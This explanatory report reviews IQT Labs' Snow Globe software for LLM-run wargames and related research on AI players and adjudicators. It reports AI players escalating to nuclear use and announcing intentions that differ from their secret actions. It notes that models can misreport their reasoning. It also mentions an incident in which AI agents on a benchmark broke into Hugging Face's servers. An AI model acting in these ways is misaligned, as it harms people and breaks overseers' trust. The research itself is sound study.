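# Snow Globe: IQT Labs' software for playing open-ended wargames with language models

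## What Snow Globe is and how it runs a game

Snow Globe is open-source software for playing wargames with language models (LLMs), AI systems that produce text in response to text. Hogan and Brennen published its design and code in April 2024 in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, along with two trial games, one about an accident with a robot and one about a crisis between two invented countries. Models can fill every role: the players who make decisions, the moderator who says what happens next, and an analyst who answers questions after the game. People can take over any of these roles. The software is named after the toy because it contains a simulated crisis the way a snow globe contains a snowstorm.

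Daniel Hogan and Andrea Brennen wrote it at IQT Labs, the research arm of In-Q-Tel. In-Q-Tel is the innovation and venture arm of the US intelligence community, as GovFresh described it in *In-Q-Tel wants to talk to people interested in open source software* (2021). That background shows in the design: the software can run entirely on a laptop, which matters to people who may not send their information to an outside company. Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues (2025), in *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, an article in a CIA journal, call it a proof of concept, and that is about the right expectation to bring to it. (The first author is the same Andrea Brennen; the journal misspells the name.)

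### Two kinds of wargame

Hogan and Brennen define a wargame as a decision-making game about a realistic situation for one or more human players. It doesn't have to involve an enemy or a war, so a hospital rehearsing for a flood is playing a wargame. Strictly speaking, a game with no human players is only a "simulated wargame", but Hogan and Brennen don't insist on the distinction.

The players' freedom to choose their actions matters most when automating these games. In a rule-bound wargame, which Hogan and Brennen call "quantitative", players pick from a fixed list of moves and the rules determine the results. In an open-ended wargame, which they call "qualitative", players describe their actions in their own words and may do anything possible in real life. If the next turn depends on what the players did, a moderator has to decide the results of their actions, which is called adjudication.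 Most tabletop exercises, in which a group talks through its response to an incident, are open-ended.

Hogan and Brennen take their model case from the RAND Corporation, the American defence research institute, where two divisions built rival versions of a "Cold War Game" in the 1950s. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) reconstructs both versions from the archives.

The mathematicians' version ran for two weeks. Its players jointly managed nineteen countries, each with an economy of five commodities, and the rules quantified nearly everything. One rule set the damage from a hydrogen-bomb attack at 50% of the target's capital, 30% of its population and 30% of its military, provided that nobody had hit the attacker earlier that year or the target the year before. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, wanted expert judgement to be used in building the model but not in playing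 the game. He wrote that the human player "acts as something like an analogue computer".

RAND's social scientists thought this absurd and built their own game. Specialists on each region played the governments and did not have to choose from a list of moves. Referees could reject a move only if it was unreasonable given the country's past decisions or relied on weapons the country did not have. Players submitted their moves to the referees in secret, and the referees could leak part of a move to the other side or pass on false information. A separate committee played "Nature", which covered famines, inventions, the deaths of important people and other events that no government controls. The group played four rounds between February 1955 and April 1956. In the last round, thirteen people from RAND and the State Department worked nearly full-time for a month.

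The mathematicians' game went nuclear several times, while the social scientists' game never did. In one round of the mathematicians' game, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, in charge of a synthetic Middle East, then occupied them both. Emery attributes the social scientists' result to their game's realism, which made players feel the weight of their decisions. That may well be right, but the games also had different players and rules, and a handful of rounds is too few to isolate the effect of realism. Emery grants that nobody is certain why the mathematicians' players were so quick to use the bomb. A single run of the open-ended game took a month of thirteen experts' time, which made it too expensive to repeat twenty times to see how much the outcome varied.

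### Why machines got the rule-bound games first

A game with a fixed list of moves and a table of results is easy to turn into a computer program. RAND did this in the 1980s with what became the RAND Strategy Assessment System. *The RAND Strategy Assessment Center* (Davis and Winnefeld, 1983) describes an automated game in which decision models following rules of thumb replaced the human teams, while another model worked out the military operations. The decision models could choose only among strategies that analysts had written beforehand. RAND researchers called these strategies "analytic war plans", and the more detailed ones "branched scripts".

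This helped analysts. Davis (1989), in *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents*, a note on the models that played the Soviet side, argued that they could now vary an opponent's strategy and study the effect, whereas most combat simulations left the strategy hidden in their data. But each new player took a lot of work. Hogan and Brennen quote a RAND progress report in which the researchers expected to spend most of 1984 turning sources such as prose descriptions into fewer than half a dozen models of escalation, the move towards more severe conflict. In Snow Globe, the prose description goes directly into the program. Hogan and Brennen acknowledge, however, that RAND's older system could explore its one subject, large-scale conflict, in far more detail than theirs can.

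To automate an open-ended game, a program must read a situation nobody foresaw and write a sensible reply, without having trained on examples of that particular game. Language models can do this, but most early experiments with them still had players choose from fixed options. Hogan and Brennen cite two LLM wargames that allowed 7 and 27 types of move, and a third that consisted of 21 either-or choices. The closest precedent they found was work on matrix games, where the outcome of a move depends on listed reasons why it would or would not succeed.

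The two-way split is a little too coarse, because it runs together the freedom of the players and the freedom of whoever decides the results. Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Shall We Play a Game?*, reviewed 100 studies of AI in wargames and sorted them by asking two separate questions: how much may the players invent, and how much may the adjudicator invent? Some of their examples:

| | Adjudicator applies fixed rules | Adjudicator may invent results |
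|---|---|---|
| **Players choose from fixed moves** | Chess, Go, StarCraft | Free Kriegsspiel |
| **Players may invent moves** | Diplomacy, The Resistance: Avalon | Model United Nations, matrix games |

The mixed cases justify the extra question. In Free Kriegsspiel, a nineteenth-century Prussian training game, players could only move army pieces around, but the umpire had wide discretion over what came of it. In the board game Diplomacy it is the other way round: players bargain in whatever words they like, and then the rules settle the moves mechanically. That helps explain why researchers had an AI system playing Diplomacy at a strong human level by 2022, while games with freedom on both sides had hardly any automation at all. (A revised version of the review, from October 2025, adds a further dimension, the novelty a game provides to its observers.)

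Snow Globe's crisis game belongs in the bottom right corner of the table because language models both play and adjudicate it. A model may act out of character as a player, and separately, a model adjudicating the game may invent a result that makes no sense. Matlin and colleagues warn that the risks compound when AI systems fill both roles, partly because fewer people are left in the game to notice problems.

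### Control, players, teams and the history

An agent called control moderates each Snow Globe game. It asks the players for their moves and, in games with opponents, writes an account of what happened as a result. Before play, control can use a short prompt to write the opening situation, suggest key players, and draft injects, which are new developments that force players to respond again. After the game, a user can ask it about what took place, such as whether anyone consulted a lawyer.

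A player has one task, which is to state what it would do. The user can give it a persona, a written description of its role and goals. For an exercise about information technology, Hogan and Brennen wrote one persona for a data scientist and another for a lawyer, and found the data scientist likelier to raise concerns about training data and the lawyer likelier to mention legal compliance. (They also tested doveish and hawkish national leaders in the crisis game.)

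Players can form teams. Control treats a team as a single player. The team receives the situation and sends back one response. To produce it, the team collects an answer from each member and passes them all to a designated leader, who merges them into one. A player can belong to several teams, and a team can contain other teams as long as it doesn't end up inside itself.

All of these agents work from the history, an ordered list of text entries, each tagged with the agent it belongs to. The history is the whole state of the game. This is the biggest difference from a rule-bound simulation, which would store a country's ten nuclear weapons as a number and subtract two when the country fired two. In Snow Globe, the opening text gives the invented country of Azuristan ten weapons, and whether it has eight after firing two depends on a language model reading the history correctly and writing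 something consistent with it. There is no separate record to check the model's text against. Hogan and Brennen therefore leave out games in which exact positions on a complicated map matter.

On each turn, the program builds a prompt for the player's language model from the history so far, the player's persona and a question. The standard question is "What action or actions do you take in response?", but the game's designer can substitute a more specific one. The program adds the model's answer to the history, so the next prompt includes it. If the player is human, a web page displays the same prompt and waits for them to type an answer.

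Snow Globe can hide information using the same histories that record the game. In the simplest games, everyone shares one history, which control maintains. If the designer wants secrets, each player or team gets its own history, possibly with entries missing. For example, if one government moves troops at night, the move is recorded in its own history but not its rival's. The rival's model can't react to the move because it never appears in the model's prompt. RAND's referees manually controlled what each team knew by carrying moves between the teams.

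The program randomises the model's output, so no two runs come out the same. Hogan and Brennen see this as an advantage because real crises depend on small details that no scenario contains, so they think it makes more sense to look at the spread of results over many runs than to expect one correct answer. They also gave the model no extra training or sample answers for any particular game, so it relies on its general training for subjects such as recalls or border disputes.

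### A chess robot breaks a child's finger

The simpler of the two trial games simulates HAIWIRE, a card exercise that IQT Labs made for groups who want to rehearse responding to an AI incident. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) defines such an incident as undesirable or unexpected behaviour by an AI system that causes or could cause harm to people or property. It need not involve an attacker. In 2021, IQT and BNH.AI analysed 169 publicly reported incidents and found that 95% were unintentional.

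In the card version, a group draws one of twenty incidents at random and agrees on a response plan. It then draws from a pile of forty injects, cards that introduce new developments, and revises the plan after each one. In the simulation, a single AI player stood in for the whole group. With no opponent, there was nothing to adjudicate. The cards supplied each new development regardless of what the player had said, and the history alternated between cards and answers.

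The sample game that Hogan and Brennen published begins with a card called "King's Ransom", in which a technology company's chess-playing robot fractures the finger of its seven-year-old opponent during a tournament. The AI player, acting as the company's management, replied with six actions. It would apologise to the child's family and support the medical treatment, investigate the robot's design and programming, recall and upgrade the product if it found a fault, train staff in safety, keep the family, the chess community and the public informed, and continue researching safer robots.

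Then came the inject, "Need to Know Basis", in which employees are furious because most of them learned of the accident online or from outsiders and nobody has told them what the company is doing. The first answer had not named employees among the people to keep informed. The second answer drew on the game's history to connect the complaint to the chess robot. It offered open forums for staff, better communication outside the company, a role for employees in analysing incidents, and continuous improvement. It also promised to share all relevant information with all employees.

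The response covers the human and institutional sides of the accident as well as the technical one, and Hogan and Brennen judge it well-rounded for that reason. But it reads like a corporate press release, and it omits the most urgent decision, which is whether the robot should keep playing against children during the investigation. The AI player proposes recalling the robot only if the investigation finds a problem. In later guidance, Brennen writes that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, so every system needs a short-term containment plan drawn up before deployment. Brennen also asks who is responsible for decisions during an incident, and the AI player's lists don't assign any of the tasks to anyone.

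Hogan and Brennen did not compare the answers with any that people gave, so nobody knows whether a human group would have done better. They do report that a full simulated game took less than a minute on a consumer graphics card, compared with twenty minutes or more for a small group of people.

The simulation leaves out much of what happens in those twenty minutes. In a real room, the company's lawyer might well object to telling every employee everything while the child's family could still sue. An engineer might want the robot switched off that afternoon, and someone in sales might disagree. The group has to settle these arguments, and in doing so it learns who has the authority to settle them. In the simulation, a single player writes the list and has nobody to argue with. Nobody learns anything by taking part, either, and Hogan and Brennen name the education of participants as the chief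 benefit of having humans play.

A team of AI players with different personas would bring back some of the variety but little of the argument, because the members answer separately and never reply to one another. Any disagreement between the lawyer and the engineer reaches the final plan only if the leader includes it.

### The software after its release

Users could choose from the start between running models on their own machines and using OpenAI's commercial models over the internet. Among small open models, Hogan and Brennen got the best results from a version of Mistral 7B, which has seven billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and fits on an ordinary gaming laptop. The software continued to use this kind of model by default, but on the project's page, *Snow Globe*, IQT Labs advised people to try OpenAI's models "for better results". Users who had to keep information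 in-house could therefore expect worse results.

IQT Labs released Snow Globe's code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. Later releases added more support for human players. In release 0.3.1, a person played through two plain text boxes. Release 0.5.0 added a log-in and a chat window, and by release 0.9.0 the package included separate examples for fully simulated games and for games between people and AI.

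In the last version of the instructions, a user can set up a new game by editing one text file, which contains a scenario of perhaps 200 to 600 words and a list of players and their goals. Games in this format should have at least one human player. The worked example is based on the Soviet submarine that ran aground near a Swedish naval base in 1981, with the countries renamed Taigastan and Glacia. The scenario still mentions Olof Palme and the base at Karlskrona, so a model that had learned about the crisis in training could recognise it and recall how it ended, which would spoil the game as a test of judgement. The same problem could affect a larger addition that Brennan and colleagues describe, a link to a dataset of 496 historical crises for use as ready-made scenarios.

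IQT Labs archived the repository on 18 March 2026, a little under two years after the first release. Users can still copy and run the code, but the repository is now read-only, so any further work on Snow Globe will have to happen in a copy.

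## Whether an AI player can stand in for a decision-maker

The chess-robot game showed that a language model can write a plausible plan. To stand in for a president or a general, an AI player would also have to choose what such a person would choose. Hogan and Brennen's second trial game, a crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, gives good evidence that AI players act on the goals in their personas. Later experiments, some of which included human players for comparison, give much less reason to think that AI players decide as people would.

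### Sixty runs of one crisis

Azuristan is a corrupt, Western-backed democracy with ten nuclear weapons. Its neighbour Crimsonia is an autocracy with eight nuclear weapons and a slightly larger military. The Azuristani province of Tyriana, where most people are ethnic Crimsonians, declares independence. Its leaders ask Crimsonia to defend them and say they want to join it. One AI player acts as president of Azuristan and another as premier of Crimsonia. On each move, the two players write their plans without seeing each other's, and control decides what happens.

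Each leader can have a dovish or a hawkish persona, written as a one-sentence goal. The doves must "avoid war at all costs" and pursue their national aim only "if possible". That aim is Azuristan's sovereignty for one leader and the unity of the Crimsonian people for the other. The hawks must achieve the same aims "even if it requires starting a war".

Hogan and Brennen published the first move of a game between two doves. The president proposed talks, money for Tyriana and a publicity campaign for national unity, but also more troops on the border. If war looked imminent, the president would consider negotiating a peaceful division of the country. The premier supported Tyriana's independence, proposed mediation and trade, and suggested keeping troops out of the province.

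The experiment used three pairings of personas, each run twenty times with a single move covering one year. The published results give only the number of runs with armed conflict. The intervals below were calculated for this report from those counts, using Wilson's method, and show the range of underlying rates that would fit each result.

| Azuristan | Crimsonia | Runs with armed conflict | 95% interval |
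|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | Dove | 1 of 20 | 1–24% |
| Dove | Hawk | 4 of 20 | 8–42% |
| Hawk | Hawk | 14 of 20 | 48–85% |

The jump from 4 to 14 is unlikely to be due to chance. A two-sided Fisher's exact test, also calculated for this report, gives p ≈ 0.004, meaning that chance alone would produce a split at least this unusual about four times in a thousand. The same test gives p ≈ 0.34 for the difference between 1 and 4, so it is unclear from these runs whether a hawkish premier makes war more likely when the president is a dove.

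Hogan and Brennen conclude that repeated runs can reveal causal links between policies, or even personalities, and outcomes. The causal reasoning is sound within the simulation. Only the goals changed between pairings, so that change caused the extra wars. But no run varied a policy, such as sanctions or a limit on troops near the border. "Personality" also overstates what was varied, which was a sentence giving a leader permission to start a war. An impatient president, or one who fears humiliation, might end up in a war that no stated goal mentions, and the experiment doesn't test for that.

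Hogan and Brennen also left out the fourth pairing, a hawkish Azuristan against a dovish Crimsonia. Without it, the jump to 14 has two possible explanations. War may require both countries to be hawkish, or Azuristan's goals may matter more than Crimsonia's, because Azuristan is losing a province and might fight for it even against a dovish neighbour. The game comes with the software as a ready-made example, so anyone with a copy could run the missing twenty games.

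Hogan and Brennen also don't explain how they decided which runs in the table contained armed conflict, which could mean anything from a skirmish with Tyrianan separatists to a nuclear exchange. They don't name the model used for the sixty runs either. Control wrote the ending of every run, so the players did not produce the wars on their own.

Even a flawless count would describe only how one model responds to one scenario. The interval of 48–85% allows for chance variation across twenty runs, but not for the possibility that real presidents behave differently from the model. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, compare this kind of error to a butcher's thumb on the scale, which makes a steak weigh a few ounces too much no matter how many times the butcher weighs it. Similarly, another thousand runs would narrow the interval without making the model more like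 a president.

Hogan and Brennen warn against trusting the raw probabilities much, and present the experiment as a test of realism. The test is useful because a simulation in which leaders' goals made no difference would be broken, but it is easy to pass. A one-line program that declared war 70% of the time whenever both leaders were hawks would also pass.

### What happened when experts played the same game

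A better test is to have people and models play the same game separately. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues did this in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), using an imagined crisis near the Taiwan Strait in which many small Chinese militia vessels confront an American aircraft carrier and its escorts. In the latest version of the study, 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised the US president. In the first move, they recommended when crews should fire and how they should use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams planned a response. The two moves had 21 possible actions in total.

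GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played 80 games in each configuration. In each game, a single model wrote a discussion among the six members of an imaginary team and then the team's decisions.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions at rates that did not differ significantly from the experts', compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. In an earlier version with only 107 experts, Lamparth and colleagues had found 13 matches for GPT-3.5 and 8 for GPT-4. A larger sample makes real differences easier to detect, so the rise in matches suggests that the agreement was not just due to having too few experts. But counting matches treats every action as equally important, and GPT-3.5, which had the most matches, was also the most likely of the three to fire on the Chinese vessels.

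The models were not consistently more aggressive than the human experts. All three were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but after the misfire they were also more likely to increase defence production. GPT-4 and GPT-4o made more use of the AI weapon for targeting.

The models were also less likely than the experts to stay restrained. After a de-escalatory first move, 65% of the experts' second moves were aggressive, compared with 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o. The experts' figure is uncertain, with an interval of 50–78%. "Aggressive" is also a very broad label, which in the published scoring list covers economic punishment, intelligence-gathering and even defending.

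The simulated discussions were the least human part. The imaginary advisers made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, even when the prompt told them to keep talking until they agreed. Lamparth and colleagues call this "farcical harmony", though they found the newer models' discussions somewhat better. Longer discussions also led to more aggressive decisions, so an experimental setting unrelated to the crisis changed the advice the president would have received.

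Changing the players' characters, by contrast, made no statistically significant difference to any model's actions. Lamparth and colleagues varied the age, gender and professional background of the imaginary advisers, and also tried describing everyone on a team as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths".

Hogan and Brennen cite this finding and say that in their own game the effect of the persona is "evident". The two results are compatible, because the experiments changed different things. Lamparth and colleagues changed who the advisers were and left their orders alone. The president still wanted them to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. Hogan and Brennen changed the orders. When Lamparth and colleagues did the same, by removing the president's priorities from the briefing, the models' first moves changed too. (Oddly,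 GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese vessels more often with the priorities than without them, although one of them was to avoid escalation.)

The games also differed in other ways, including whether players chose from a menu or wrote free text, so this explanation isn't proven. But if it is right, it limits what a persona can do. Two officials with identical orders may act very differently, and a game meant to represent one of them has to capture that difference. Snow Globe's data scientist and lawyer personas did raise different concerns, but that is easier than making different decisions.

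These OpenAI models are now old, and tests of newer ones have not settled the question. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3, the same briefings and menus of actions that American business students had used in four crisis simulations. The models picked the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of 63 decisions in the first round, and in 16% to 33% of 45 decisions in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students 17% to 33% of the time, which is about the same as the models' second-round agreement. However, the students weren't experienced officials, and a second class might not have agreed with the first very often either.

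### Why AI players escalate

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) designed nuclear crises in which three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played opposing leaders. They played 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both leaders announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. They had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, described in words without numbers or rankings.

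At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Eight of the options were concessions, and no model ever chose one. When the models de-escalated, they only reduced the violence. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two times GPT-5.2's choice was escalated to all-out war by the game's accident rule, which occasionally replaced a leader's choice with a more violent one.

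GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it was restrained and lost all four of its matches against other models. With one, it won six out of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. Payne suspects that training on human ratings had made the model reluctant to escalate, and that this reluctance gave way when restraint meant certain defeat. Each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, though, so Payne can't fully separate the deadline's effect from the effect of the rest of the scenario.

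Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute models' trouble de-escalating to the texts they are trained on. The classics of nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and there is far less writing on how to stop a war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, but they voice their doubts in private meetings that are absent from the training data. This explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie did not test it.

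League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect the game is the cause instead. They set up a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, and let the AI players choose their own aims and describe their moves freely. The crisis ended without war. When they gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players still found a way out of the crisis. When they then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. The evidence is thin because they ran each version only a few times, with a model they don't name. They acknowledge that it doesn't show which explanation is right.

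Snow Globe's sixty runs point the same way, with more repetitions. The players wrote free text, as League and Dawson's did, and wars became far more common when the stated goals allowed them. Payne's prompts may have pushed in that direction too. One scenario told the rising power that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited this as a reason to press its advantage. It also seems relevant that the dovish president of Azuristan, under orders to avoid war at all costs, was willing to consider dividing the country, while Payne's leaders never conceded anything. (The models were different, and mentioning a last resort is easier than choosing it.)

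The choice of model also matters. In one of Payne's scenarios, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns without either side using a nuclear weapon. When Claude and Gemini played the same scenario, they reached threats of strategic nuclear attack within 16 turns. Each is a single game, but the contrast suggests that objectives don't explain everything. League and Dawson propose a sensible next step, which is to run one model in one scenario a few hundred times, varying whether players write free text or choose from a menu, and whether they set their own goals or receive them from the game. Snow Globe could run the free-text games, but the leaders in its published experiment never chose their own goals.

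Small changes to the set-up can matter as much as the objectives. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tried to calm a version of Mistral 7B, the family of small models that Hogan and Brennen recommend. The model played eight countries over fourteen simulated days, choosing from 27 actions, with ten runs for each change. Each country received an escalation score for its actions:

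| Change to the set-up | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Almost no randomness in the output | 3.33 | 48% |
| Model first writes private thoughts on balancing aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Model first writes private thoughts on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Elbaum and Panter find this reassuring and conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. The finding is reassuring for someone who wants a calmer adviser, but they tested only one model and did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their national aims.

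The same result is a problem for anyone using the model to represent a government. If fewer than fifty extra words in the prompt can halve the escalation, a researcher has to know which version of the prompt resembles the government, and the simulation can't show which one does. Randomness is a particular problem for Snow Globe, because the amount of randomness in its output may itself change how many runs end in war. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again unchanged, changed the models' decisions.

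### Whether the results are about people at all

Panda and Reddie make the more basic objection that treating games between models as wargames is a "category error", because they regard a wargame as a way to study human judgement under pressure. Games between models produce data about language models instead. They also lose much of the value of a human game, which comes from asking players afterwards why they ignored a piece of intelligence or how their team persuaded itself to attack. Models will give reasons if asked, but League and Dawson warn that models can misreport their reasoning.

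The difficulty remains in games that mix people and AI players. According to a 2025 commentary in Defense One, people are good at reading other people but often misread machines. If a human player misjudges an AI opponent, the mistake may reveal little about how that player would judge a human rival.

Panda and Reddie's objection is right about the existing experiments, but it need not apply to every possible model. If a model reliably predicted what officials would do, its games would be informative about officials even if it reasoned differently. But the comparisons by Lamparth and colleagues and by Solopova and colleagues did not find such a model. Payne also says these simulations are valuable only if they are calibrated against human reasoning.

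Calibration is hardest where the games would be most useful, because there has been no war between nuclear powers that could serve as a check. League and Dawson suggest comparing models with human players, mathematically optimal strategies and historical crises. But a model can reproduce the historical record perfectly and still be useless in a new crisis. In a set of Napoleonic games they ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

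Others doubt that calibration would ever be enough. Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that models can't capture how odd people are. Human players arrive with grudges against the organiser and favourites among the other players. They forget things, and even the best-informed of them have far less information to draw on than a language model does. Cohen thinks these apparent flaws make human games more realistic, because decision-makers in real conflicts have them too.

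Cohen offers no experiment to support the strong prediction that models will probably never play certain open-ended games as professionals do. A designer could write a grudge into a Snow Globe persona or remove entries from a player's history to imitate forgetting. But the designer would have to decide what the player forgets and when, and Cohen points out that the pattern of human forgetting in these games isn't clear.

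## How an AI adjudicator decides what happens

Players in Snow Globe only state their plans, and control, the referee, writes what happens as a result. Even an AI player that imitated a president perfectly would therefore not decide whether a game ended in war. Wargamers have argued for two centuries about how much freedom a referee should have in deciding outcomes.

### Rules, judgement and mixtures of the two

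In the 1820s, Prussian officers playing Kriegsspiel used tables and dice to work out what a cannon did to a line of infantry. This was slow, and by the 1870s many umpires relied on their own judgement instead (Epstein 2026, *Thumb on the scale*). Hanley (2017), in *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm*, adds that looser refereeing became more common as wargaming spread abroad after Prussia's victories in 1866 and 1870.

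Modern handbooks still recognise both methods and a mixture of the two. Under rigid adjudication, predetermined rules and data decide the result, as with the fixed percentages that RAND's mathematicians used for bomb damage. This limits the referee's biases but works poorly for moves that the rule writers didn't anticipate. Under free adjudication, referees decide using their professional judgement and experience. Semi-rigid adjudication starts with the rulebook's result, which the lead referee may change or overrule. Epstein takes these definitions from the Naval War College's *War Gamers' Handbook*.

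Snow Globe is at the free end, since control uses no tables or dice. Control passes the players' plans to its language model with the instruction "Weave these plans into a cohesive narrative of what happens in the next month". The game's designer can change the one-month period. Control's answer goes into the history, and from then on the players treat it as fact.

With that instruction alone, little might happen that a player hadn't planned. Real crises also include riots, terrorist attacks and other events that no leader ordered. RAND's social scientists left these to their "Nature" committee. Hogan and Brennen expected this to be hard to automate and were surprised that adding "Include unexpected consequences" to the instructions was enough.

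Both instructions call for a cohesive story, without requiring the adjudicator to judge which outcome is most likely or whether each plan succeeds. These goals can conflict, because talks often drag on for a month without anyone giving way, and that makes a poor story.

### One month in Tyriana

The published move between the two dovish leaders covers a single month. Much of control's account repeats what the leaders had just said they would do:

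| In control's account | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Talks, tighter border security and a campaign for national unity | The president's plan |
| Support for Tyriana, talks, appeals to shared heritage, a restrained military and trade | The premier's plan |
| Foreign governments press both sides, and some threaten sanctions | Partly the president's plan, which mentioned foreign pressure on Crimsonia |
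| Several key Tyrianan leaders defect to Azuristan | New |
| Ethnic tensions flare up elsewhere in both countries | New |

Control's account omits the president's offer of money, although it was one of the most concrete proposals in either plan. The president offered infrastructure projects, development funding and tax breaks for businesses on condition that Tyriana stayed in Azuristan. This offer is also the most obvious explanation for the defections. If it persuaded Tyrianan leaders to change sides, the president's policy is working and the president should probably offer more; otherwise, the president was just lucky. Control's account says the defections happened "unexpectedly" and gives no cause, so neither leader can learn much from them.

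The plans could also have caused the unrest. The president played down ethnic differences while the premier gave speeches about Crimsonian heritage, and these rival campaigns might well stir people up. But in the scenario, only Tyriana has a Crimsonian majority, and Control's account doesn't show who is quarrelling with whom elsewhere in Azuristan.

The foreign pressure is the best part of the move's adjudication. The president hoped other governments would pressure Crimsonia, but they pressured both countries, which is a believable way for a plan to go partly wrong.

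However, control does not settle the main conflict between the plans. The president expected Tyriana to remain in Azuristan, while the premier backed its independence. Hogan and Brennen note that an adjudicator may need to find a plausible resolution when players have conflicting aims, but control has both leaders carry out their plans and leaves the region's future undecided. A stalemate after one month would be realistic, but a useful account of one would include what each side offered and what the other refused. A current model would very likely write a better account than this one from 2024, although the prompt would still lack an instruction to include those details.

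### Does the game need hallucination?

Hogan and Brennen report that when adjudication goes badly, control often repeats itself from one move to the next or departs from the players' plans, usually by inventing plans that no player made. Still, they argue that a model that never hallucinates, meaning one that never presents false or unfounded statements as fact, "would create more problems than it solves".

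Their argument is brief, but its steps seem to be these:

1. An open-ended game needs plans and outcomes that are not in the scenario.
2. To supply them, a model must write things that its input doesn't contain.
3. Writing things that the input doesn't contain is hallucination.
4. So a model that never hallucinated could neither play nor adjudicate the game.

The third step is wrong. When control invents the defections in Tyriana, it can't be mistaken about them, because Tyriana doesn't exist and the scenario leaves the question open. The defections might be implausible or clash with earlier events, but these would be flaws like those in a novel's plot, not hallucinations.

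Suppose control had written that the premier ordered troops into Tyriana. This time control would be wrong, because the game's history includes the premier's actual plan, which suggested keeping them out. Both players would then read about the invasion and respond to it in their next moves. A model that never made this mistake would be a better adjudicator, and avoiding it wouldn't remove anything the game needs.

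The adjudicator should be free to invent events but has to be accurate about what the players said. Hogan and Brennen come close to this when they say the game needs "well-grounded creativity". They may still be right that training a model to avoid unsupported statements could also make its stories less inventive, though they don't test this. A designer could avoid that problem by having a second model check each account against the players' plans before it enters the history.

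Some cases would still be hard to classify. If control writes that Crimsonian soldiers crossed the border, a local commander may have acted alone, which is a legitimate unexpected event, or the premier may have ordered it, which means control has invented a plan. If the account mentions only the crossing, a researcher counting wars might count it either way.

### Who started the wars?

Each of the sixty runs of the crisis game lasted only one move, so no leader could respond to anything, and all nineteen armed conflicts took place in text that control wrote.

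In some runs, a leader may have ordered an attack. In others, control may have turned two cautious deployments into a battle, especially if its prompt included an instruction to add unexpected consequences. Hogan and Brennen don't say whether the sixty runs used that instruction. The one war between two doves is the most likely to have started this way. Control may also have prevented wars by writing a peaceful ending after hawks had ordered an invasion.

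Hawkish goals still led to more wars, but it is unclear how much the plans determined each outcome before control ruled. There were 14 wars in 20 games between hawks. Fourteen pairs of plans may have made war certain while the other six ruled it out, or all 20 pairs may have been much alike, each with a 70% chance that control would write a war. Control ruled on each pair only once, so either possibility fits the count.

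A follow-up experiment could test whether the players' plans or control's rulings determine the outcome. Researchers would save the sixty pairs of plans and ask readers, without showing them the personas, to mark every plan that ordered an attack. Control would then rule on each pair twenty times with the sentence about unexpected consequences and twenty times without it, producing 2,400 short texts. Most pairs ending the same way nearly every time would point to the plans, while the same pair ending in war about half the time would point to control. Repeating the test with a different model as control would show how much the choice of adjudicator matters.

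### The same referee, twice

Epstein published a similar experiment in October 2026, using a different system. The exercise was about an incident that July in which AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The players followed a script, and for each action they gave the odds of success and arguments for and against. The adjudicator turned these into a target number and a bonus or penalty, and a roll of a twenty-sided die decided whether the action succeeded. Epstein took 378 actions from nine games, kept every die roll the same and changed only the adjudicator.

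In one case, a player claimed a 60% chance of success and the die showed 10. The rulebook set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging freely, set the target at 12 and added nothing, so the same action failed on the same roll.

Epstein then had two AI judges rule on the same actions again. Some of their outcomes changed:

| AI judge | Semi-rigid adjudication | Free adjudication |
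|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Epstein acknowledges that a judge starting from the rulebook's number was bound to vary less than one ruling freely, but the experiment measures the difference. Under free adjudication, about one action in seven switched between success and failure when the same judge ruled again. Replacing one company's model with the other's raised that share by only about three percentage points, and nine games are too few to confirm the increase.

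Epstein also tried a panel of four models, using the median of their estimates. The panel disagreed with the rulebook on 40 of the 378 outcomes, changing 24 failures to successes and 16 successes to failures. Because these changes largely cancelled out, the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279, so comparing success rates alone would miss most of the disagreement.

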